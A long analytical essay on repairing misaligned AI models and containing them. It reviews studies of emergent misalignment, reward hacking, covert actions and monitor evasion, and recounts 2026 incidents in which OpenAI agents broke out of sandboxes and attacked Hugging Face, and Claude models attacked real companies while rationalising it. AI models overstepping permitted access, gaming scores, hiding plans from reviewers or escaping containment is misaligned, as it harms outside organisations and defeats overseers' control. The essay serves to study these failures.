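Developers can also create a fault by accident and find it afterwards. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In work at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it by training models on several kinds of bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained one version of GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

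Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

The researchers also found a possible explanation, a pattern of activity inside the model that usually accompanies the speech of morally dubious characters. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned copies, those copies gave fewer malicious answers. A model trained on a great deal of fiction can imitate villains as well as helpful assistants. Training on bad advice seems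 to have made the model act like a villain, and training on a little good advice seems to have made it act like an assistant again.

If that is right, emergent misalignment may be unusually easy to repair, because the well-behaved character was there all along. Wang and colleagues say that light training won't necessarily remove other kinds of misalignment. Even with emergent misalignment, some bad behaviours on a broader set of questions had not returned to their original level by the end of the repair. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The shop could end up with an agent that is pleasant in conversation but writes a checkout page that thieves can exploit.

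In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise doubts about how long such a repair lasts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed to cure it, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They used one model and mainly one kind of advice, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites other groups that found several quick ways to reverse the misalignment. There is therefore fairly good evidence that misalignment can be reduced, but less evidence that the reduction lasts.

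Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is a more realistic source of the same trouble. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that they pass. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to do this on some of the company's real training tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat-like requests then made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they remained misaligned when working as agents. This is another example of Yudkowsky's second barrel, since developers who had tested only conversations would have thought the training had worked.

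An independent experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also found that misalignment rose as models learned to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to. Both groups of researchers could largely prevent this rise with "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat on the task, but it doesn't seem to become generally malicious. A developer who wants an honest coding agent would still need to fix the cheating.

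*Shallow Beliefs* also reports a failed attempt to get the same protection by training a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. Interviewing a repaired model is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

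### Fewer covert actions

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train scheming-like behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They concentrated on covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They trained the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. In a broad range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

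That is a thirtyfold reduction, in models far more capable than those in most of the experiments above. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers edited the reasoning to see whether this mattered. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the rate of covert actions. Models that recognised the test behaved better. The researchers could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement, so the size of the reduction in real use is unknown.

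A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested will look safer inside the container than it is outside.

### Ten failures in small models, and one larger one

The broadest evidence of successful repair so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had automated the repair of a few such faults.

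Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five public benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one the repair closed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that repairs closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents never saw and in models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals for almost every fault. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

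Two details of the experiment bear on premise 4. First, the methods were mostly well known, and 98% of the proposals for sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, so reducing a fault of this kind didn't take a scientific breakthrough. Second, when the agents worked with only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. An agent that learns only not to copy customer records to a hidden file may be no more trustworthy with the passwords.

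A monitor found that the agents making the repairs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, though some agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Because the agents were trying to get a high score, Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their access to the hidden benchmark, and this containment is part of the reason the result is credible.

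Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They assigned the repair to Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, which tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and gave the early Opus 4.8 an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Fixing one fault can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues scored all ten faults together. They also rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested.

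This is encouraging for anyone who expects less capable systems to help repair more capable ones. But the early version was unfinished, and nobody had found it scheming. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Hobbhahn expects such training to be a problem, and compares it to a trader attending a workshop on obeying the law and then returning to a job that pays only for profit. If developers keep rewarding an agent for finishing tasks, the pressure to finish may eventually outweigh what it learned about honesty, so they may need to repeat the repair throughout training.

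### Faults nobody has listed

In nearly all these experiments, researchers knew which fault they were looking for and could measure it. The results are therefore good evidence about whether training can reduce a known fault, but much weaker evidence about whether developers could establish that a capable system no longer has a hidden one. Premise 4 looks too strong for known faults in present models, but the experiments neither confirm nor refute it for capable systems that conceal their aims.

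One obstacle is that even a large test can miss a rare fault. An agent that sabotages one task in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of being caught in the act during a test of 1,000 tasks, but it would sabotage about 100 of a million real tasks. A scheming agent might sabotage this rarely because it would wait for good opportunities. Developers who see no sabotage have no examples to train against, and some faults are so rare or new that nobody has built a benchmark for them.

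Another obstacle is that people may wrongly believe the repair has succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a programme in which each generation of AI helps align the next. The AI might sabotage the research, or the researchers might find no solution and know it. They might also produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious error that neither humans nor AIs have noticed. Such an error is more dangerous than an acknowledged failure, because developers who know they have failed can keep the AI contained.

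Some tests can examine a model's internal activity rather than its behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding problems in a way that taught it to cheat. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, though it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. However, its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. Examining its internal activity would have given evaluators reason to suspect a problem that the main test missed, as an independent test should.

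Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and were comparing a model with a copy of itself from just before a brief period of training. Hobbhahn still thinks detection methods could become good enough to rule out hidden scheming in slightly superhuman models, which could then help build better ones. He worries that developers are investing too little to get there in time.

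### Repair or a fresh start

Developers who find a fault can delete the faulty version and train again from an earlier one instead of repairing it. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that 5% of new models are untrustworthy. Of 1,000 fresh training runs, 50 produce untrustworthy models, and the weak test catches 10 of them. Of the 990 models that pass, 950 are trustworthy, or about 96%. In this example, a new model that passes the weak test is therefore as likely to be trustworthy as a repaired model that passes the strong one.

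That holds only if the first failure was bad luck. If something in the training caused it, such as a set of coding tasks that rewards cheating, the new run may fail in the same way. The table shows how much evidence a pass provides if the chance of the same failure recurring is 40%.

| What the developers do | Chance the result is untrustworthy before testing | Chance it is trustworthy after passing the weak test | After passing the strong test |
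|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the faulty version | 30% | 74% | 96% |
| Train again, first failure was bad luck | 5% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Train again, cause may still be there | 40% | 65% | 94% |

If tests work equally well on a repaired model and a newly trained one, training from scratch is the better choice whenever it is less likely to go wrong than the repair is to hide the fault. The tests probably work better on the new model. The repaired one has been trained against the developers' own checks, so any fault that remains is likely to be one those checks miss.

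Starting over with a new model also selects for concealment if developers do it often enough. A reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor* points out that restarting whenever the monitor raises an alarm has the same effect as a training method that only removes weak schemers. In the post's example, developers who restarted until a model passed would still have a 25% chance of ending up with a strong schemer. To lower that chance, they would have to change whatever keeps producing schemers. Another reader suspects that a strong schemer must first pass through a stage in which the monitor could catch it. If so, deleting the model at that stage prevents it from becoming a strong schemer, while training it against the monitor makes that outcome more likely.

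Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so how much training they lose by starting over depends on how far back they have to go. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that spent 40 steps learning to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions, while models that stopped at step 8 had learned the task and stayed aligned. In some other cases, the researchers had to stop when the model was only 75% to 87% of the way to learning the task to keep it aligned. Accepting a partly learned skill may be easier than repairing the model and then having to prove that the repair worked.

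But a developer who returns to the last checkpoint that passed every test may be starting from one in which the fault has already begun to develop. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into the training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment tests still detected nothing.

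## The case for containment as a precaution

The modest argument for containment is that developers who repair a faulty model, or delete it and train another, need somewhere to keep each version until they know whether it is safe. Its proponents mostly agree that a box will not hold a superintelligence for long and that alignment is the real task. But they think developers should contain every capable new system anyway, much as chemists wear goggles for experiments they expect to go well.

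In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a powerful AI into motivation selection, which gives the AI aims that make it safe, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Capability control includes boxing, tripwires, and deliberate limits on a system's intelligence or knowledge. Bostrom regarded it as at best a temporary and auxiliary measure, because unless people intend to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will eventually have to get its motives right.

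This is close to Yudkowsky's view that boxing is a backstop. Defenders of the precaution disagree with him about how much effort to put into the box and what developers should conclude when it stops something.

### Four levels and a limited number of questions

Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in four levels modelled on a nuclear power plant.

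The first level is the design. Commercial reactors use uranium too weakly enriched to explode like a bomb, and Turchin wants an AI that simply halts or reports an error when it fails. The second is active monitoring. In a reactor, sensors detect a rise in neutrons and trigger the control rods to drop into the core, and an AI's monitors would stop it at the first sign that it had turned against its owners or begun improving itself without permission. The third is isolation from the outside world, like the building around the reactor. The last level corresponds to the exclusion zone and consists of ways to stop an AI that has already escaped, such as a hidden switch in its code that halts it if it reads a particular string of data.

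Boxing in the ordinary sense is only the third level, and Turchin gives it roughly a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. "If we need actual boxing, we most likely already failed," he writes, crediting the thought to Yudkowsky. So although he compiled dozens of ways to confine an AI, he accepts in one sense that containment is a sign of failure. If developers have to rely on the box, the design and the monitoring have both already failed, but building the box beforehand doesn't show that either has.

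Turchin puts more faith in monitoring. He argues that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision may be briefly readable. The moment might last only a millisecond, and he concedes that the inner workings of most neural networks are opaque. He also argues that an AI in a box would find it difficult to improve itself secretly. Running a model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power, which people outside could notice.

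Turchin also thinks that any confinement will fail if people rely on it for long enough, so he suggests limiting how often they use the system. Suppose each question put to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error. The chance of avoiding such an error is about 90% over 1,000 questions, but only 37% over 10,000. He suggests saving the most capable system for problems that need it, and where possible asking it just once, for a narrower program that can do the rest. The system might write software to search for life-extending drugs, for example. People would have to check that software, because they couldn't yet trust the system that wrote it.

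Today's coding agents are a long way from this kind of rationing. If a company's agents run 500,000 commands a day, a 90% chance of getting through a single day safely requires a risk of no more than about one in five million per command. The calculation also treats every use as equally risky, whereas a scheming system might answer 999 questions honestly and lie only on the one that matters. Turchin excludes superintelligence from the scheme and thinks it would be unsafe to run even once. He guesses that confinement could work for an AI about as capable as ten people working together, which he admits is an intuitive bet, and that one equal to 1,000 people would break most of his defences.

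### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by the researcher Sam Bowman, proposes safeguards for early AGI that work like the bumpers in a bowling alley, which let a child's badly aimed ball still reach the pins. Bowman uses "early AGI" to mean systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

Developers would train a model with the usual methods and audit it several times along the way, using many techniques in parallel. For example, they might examine its internal activity or see how it behaves when it isn't playing the role of an assistant. If an audit turned up a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Once a model seemed well aligned, they would release it and keep monitoring it. If they then found a serious warning sign, they would look for the cause again.

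Bowman expects that half a dozen checks, each built to a high standard, would together catch any early AGI system misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe, though he doesn't think any single check is reliable enough on its own. To get past all of them, a model would have to plan harm without showing any sign of it in its internal activity or written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from the many that researchers had staged.

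Most of these checks detect trouble rather than block it, so they go beyond confinement. But discovering that a half-trained model is misaligned helps little if it has already done its damage, so developers need barriers as well. On a related view, even a system presumed untrustworthy can do supervised work, provided that safeguards outside the model keep it from causing severe harm.

Bowman and Yudkowsky would both stop if a model tripped one of these alarms, and both would look for what went wrong. Yudkowsky would be astonished, because he thinks a sound design never gets that far. Bowman expects some attempts to fail and plans for it, because he doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will work. He says developers should conclude that the problem is deeper if their attempts keep failing in the same ways. They should then change plans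 and try to explain why alignment looks intractable. Repeated failures of this kind are a much better sign that a project has failed than the use of containment.

The method partly worked in his own example. Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, and adjusting the training reduced them but did not eliminate them.

Bowman acknowledges that the plan largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that repeated retraining selects for models with problems that the checks miss. He thinks developers with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times, but that a handful of rounds might be too many for an unlucky team with only two or three. He also expects the approach to fail for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning, which might find ways past the checks that no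 human tester would think of.

One of his reasons for optimism is weaker than it looks. In 2025 he wrote that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But researchers are unlikely to see a fault that thorough testing can't catch, so he would probably have written the same thing even if a few such faults existed.

### Containing and aligning

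Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, uses "containment" more broadly than most. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) covered his campaign for governments to license powerful AI systems, which he thought would escape human control unless people contained them.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called containment "necessary". He described containment as securing and controlling a system, and alignment as making it care enough about humans not to harm them, and he put neither first. He wrote that people would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity", because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, and that he had met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how to do this.

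Bostrom called containment temporary because he doubted that a box could hold a superintelligence indefinitely. Suleyman thinks the need for containment is permanent because a system that keeps changing is unverified again after each change. If both are right, nobody should build a system that improves itself without limit, because it would always need a container and eventually no container would hold it. Suleyman comes close to saying this. He wants Microsoft to build systems specialised in fields such as medicine, which he expects to be easier to align and contain.

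Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the company describes the models as subordinate, aligned and contained, and accepts a narrower system in exchange for keeping control. Microsoft expects a model to fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking a rule in the code. In an interview reported in Italian in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, Suleyman says that alignment is not enough. He says containment means giving a system less autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment.

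He does not offer containment as a substitute for alignment. "If we can’t align it we should not build it," he told Axios, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, similarly wants assurance "covering both the AI itself and the system around it".

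Suleyman's rule is hard to apply without containment, because developers usually can't tell whether they can align a system until they have built some version of it.

### What the precaution buys

**Safer testing.** Some tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour. An engineer might leave a password where the shop's coding agent will find it, to see whether the agent uses it. Doing this with a real password on the machine that holds the customer records would be foolish. A container reduces the risk of such tests but doesn't remove it. Turchin points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened while the staff were simulating an accident.

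Containment gives developers time to audit and retrain a model, and outsiders time to examine it. This only helps if the model stays contained until the results are in. The testing period before release at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has shrunk from five weeks to five days, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express.

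Containment that fails to stop an attack may still limit the damage. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends giving each agent credentials limited to its task and, where possible, limited in time. If a coding agent's password expires after an hour and opens only the table of orders, someone who steals it can reach only that table, and only until the password expires. These limits work equally well whether the agent is scheming, makes a mistake or obeys a hostile instruction hidden in a file, so engineers can set them without knowing which to expect.

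Containment can give engineers early warning, because each attempt to cross a boundary leaves a record they can investigate. If an agent is allowed to connect to anything, they learn very little from its connections. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing agents' hacking skills. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and the institute found no resulting harm in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute had deliberately given those agents internet access, so it detected the transfers through monitoring rather than through a blocked connection.

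Early warning is the easiest of the four benefits to overrate. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. Turchin's hope of catching the first treacherous thought also depends on records of a model's reasoning, which may be unreliable. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, Suleyman described on CNBC an OpenAI incident in which a model had altered its own written reasoning to leave messages for a future version of itself.

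### When the safeguards fail together

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. In Turchin's example, four layers each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 0.01% of the time.

As a made-up example with two layers, suppose alignment fails 5% of the time and the container fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen 0.5% of the time, which is a tenth of the failure rate with alignment alone.

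The two safeguards probably don't fail independently, because a misaligned system is the one most likely to test the container. Suppose a misaligned system capable enough to matter escapes 60% of the time. Both safeguards then fail 3% of the time, which is still better than the 5% without containment but six times the first estimate.

The developers could easily miss this. Of 1,000 systems, 50 are misaligned and 30 of those get out. If 70 of the 950 aligned systems also cross a barrier, perhaps because of a configuration error, the container has failed 100 times in 1,000. That matches the 10% failure rate the developers assumed, so they couldn't tell from the overall rate that the container fails for 60% of the misaligned systems they built it to stop.

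Extra layers of containment help less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Turchin calculates that if 30 different measures each failed 90% of the time, all of them would fail only about 4% of the time. But he explains that such calculations can be misleading, because a capable enough agent may get through every stage or bypass them all. If there is a 20% chance that the system is that capable, the overall chance of failure is about 23% with all 30 measures, and it will stay above 20% however many more the developers add. Lowering that 20% would be more useful, for example by containing a less capable system.

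Engineers can make the layers' failures more independent, though never completely. Turchin recommends layers that act at different stages of an accident and work by different mechanisms. A sandbox and a monitor that run on the same machine and share an administrator password are closer to one layer than two.

### False confidence

Suppose the team trusts its container enough to be less careful about alignment, and alignment now fails 15% of the time. If misaligned systems defeat the container 60% of the time, alignment and containment both fail 9% of the time. The team would have been safer with its original standards and no container.

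| | Alignment fails | A misaligned system gets out | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No container, full care | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Container, independent failures | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Container, capable misaligned system | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| The same container, less care | 15% | 60% | 9% |

A competent team could end up in the last row. If it believes that the container fails 10% of the time, it expects both safeguards to fail together 1.5% of the time and thinks the container makes up for the lower standard. The real figure is six times that, because the container fails 60% of the time. At that rate, the team's alignment failures can rise only to about 8.3% before it would be safer with the higher standard and no container, compared with 50% if the container really did fail 10% of the time.

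Turchin worries about the same thing. He says riders who wear helmets are known to go faster and have worse accidents, and he expects owners of an elaborate containment system to attempt more dangerous experiments. Researchers still dispute whether helmets have this effect, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI developers relax when they have a good sandbox. The 15% therefore only illustrates what could happen.

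The comparison is also too favorable to the team without a container, because it assumes that the team would take full care. If its alignment work would have failed 12% of the time even without a container, and having one led the team to let that figure rise to 15%, the container would still reduce the overall risk from 12% to 9%.

Containment's most serious side effect has a fairly good remedy, which comes from the other side of the argument. Yudkowsky tells designers to work as if the box did not exist. A team that follows this advice sets its alignment standard first and doesn't lower it when somebody builds a better sandbox, so it stays in the third row of the table.

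Teams can also test their containment. Bowman suggests having researchers who know every safeguard build a deliberately misaligned model and see whether it can get past those safeguards. If it can, the safeguards are inadequate, but if it can't, he regards that as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in so many other ways.

### Slower work and careless rivals

Turchin estimates that his full containment system could require years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and that new forms of AI might make it obsolete immediately. Few developers would pay for such a system, and he expects simpler measures to spread more widely even if they protect less.

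Simple precautions can be irritating. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its writer's test of Claude Code, which asked for permission before taking potentially harmful actions. He often didn't understand what the agent was asking to do or why, and soon gave it blanket permission to run many common commands. A sandbox can be less of a burden, because an agent with nothing valuable in reach can run commands without asking.

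Escapes slow work down too. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had caused significant engineering costs, delayed its research and diverted staff to security and safety work, according to SC Media. The SC Media commentary says nobody knows what preventing the incident would have cost, so this doesn't prove that prevention would have been cheaper. But it does show that the cost of containment should be weighed against the losses an escape can cause.

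Competition is a harder problem. Turchin shares Byrnes's worry that a boxed AI can't stop a careless project elsewhere, and adds that effective boxing may even give that project an advantage. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that did.

Understanding AI replies that people have long delegated work to others whose aims may differ from their own, and have found ways to supervise them without losing the benefit. It argues that many of these methods should also work for AI agents, and that some should work better. That seems right for routine work such as repairing a checkout page. It is less reassuring when developers are racing to build the most capable system, because one that waits a month for test results may fall a month behind its rivals.

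But competition is an argument against every safety measure that takes time, including alignment. A developer who gives up containment because its rivals have none doesn't make those rivals safer, and it adds one more careless project to the race. Competition is a better argument for rules that apply to everyone, such as the licences Suleyman proposed in 2023. Turchin mentions Marcus's idea that AI should be one international project lasting decades, like the physics laboratory CERN. Turchin thinks an elaborate containment system could be useful there, since nobody would be racing.

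### Whether barriers create an adversary

The remaining objection is that confinement sets the system and its operators against each other. Any restriction may block something the system is trying to do, and a team that spends its time imagining escapes may come to treat the system as a prisoner.

A restriction obstructs an AI system only if the system has a goal or task that calls for what the restriction blocks. Removing the restriction doesn't change that goal or task. If the shop's agent would use the customer database whenever it could, its goals already conflict with the shop's, and the restriction only reveals the conflict. People also don't usually treat limits on access as hostile. Infosecurity Magazine notes that security staff have long applied the principle of least privilege to human users as well as software, giving each user only the access a job requires.

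Suleyman thinks the conflict has a different source. He told CNBC that if an AI thinks it has rights or deserves concern for its welfare, it will be much harder to turn off, interrupt or control. He objects to the document Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude, in which the company leaves open whether Claude has moral status. Microsoft states in its own draft code that its models are not conscious, and it forbids them to resist correction or shutdown.

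Suleyman calls this a hypothesis that still needs experiments, according to TecnoAndroid. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about their own status, then comparing how the copies respond to a shutdown order. They would have to watch what the copies did, because the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment suggests that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its behaviour, and a model that agrees it is subordinate might be no easier to switch off.

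Confinement can teach an agent to evade barriers if developers score its training carelessly. If it works through thousands of tasks inside barriers and earns a high score each time it gets round one, it will learn to look for ways round them. Removing the barriers would not help much, because the agent would then meet its first real limit outside training. Developers would do better to give no credit for a forbidden route and some credit for an honest report that the task is impossible. Microsoft in effect asks for this when it expects a model to fail a task before breaking a rule. This scoring works only if developers notice the forbidden routes.

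## What the sandbox failures of 2026 show

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training models that were rewarded for getting around restrictions, and nobody there understood in time what the models were learning. In July, agents running on those models broke out of their sandboxes and attacked another company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute then discovered that agents had attacked real organisations during tests that the two had run.

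How badly such an attack reflects on a system depends on whether a working barrier was in place, whether the system had reason to know it was a barrier, and what the system was trying to get. An agent that defeats a barrier it has recognised should alarm its developers more than one that accidentally goes through a gap they had told it didn't exist.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access, but they could all reach one shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service.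 They used the service to get onto the internet and to leave messages for one another.

Agents had been posting messages and accessing the internet since May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the managers who dealt with a crash of the service in early July did not know about it. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. By 8 July agents had found new ways onto the internet and set up another board. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

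Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they hoped to find material about the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

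The agents had good reason to know they were crossing a boundary, and some wrote as much. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another decided it should not harm real systems, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission. Others read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a developer who read only these refusals would have formed a very different opinion of the model.

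Most of the agents were trying to get a better grade. They had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw, so they kept hacking to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the extra days of work didn't improve their grades.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reached a similar conclusion about the motive. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined an attack to find out how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

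Score-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Some dropped their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior even when the goal is only to solve a puzzle.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

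Nearly all the evidence about training comes from OpenAI itself. According to a second Fortune article (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their analysis does not cover the weeks in which the habits formed. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which is a reason for caution about any account that relies on the agents' own records.

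### Anthropic's mistaken simulations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In each one, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional scenario, and its instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access. In fact the connection was open, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. There was no working barrier, and Anthropic had unknowingly misled its models.

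The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked it in four runs. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run it had reasoned that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if it was on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it wasn't. An internal research model broke into another company's application, later realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

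Anthropic concluded in July that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It contrasted its own open connection with the barrier that OpenAI's models had broken, and the Infosecurity Magazine article discussed earlier made much the same contrast.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely. The researchers also showed individual results to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier steps, and these copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system.

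Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness in pursuit of a task, together with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a mistake about permission did matter in its case.

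The two companies' cases are therefore more alike than they seemed in July, but they still differ. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to get past a working barrier, while each Claude model worked alone, stuck to its exercise and didn't try to hide its actions. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that its own training was partly to blame.

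Six of 141,006 runs involved an attack, or about one in 23,500. The rate is probably higher when a model is stuck and finds an open connection, because probably very few of those runs presented both conditions. Anthropic simulated an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. METR (2026) has found no evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations, but that result may depend on how often its tests put an agent in this position.

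### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers, which came from agents working on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped. The agents ran in a sandbox that protected the institute's own systems, and none tried to break out of it. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

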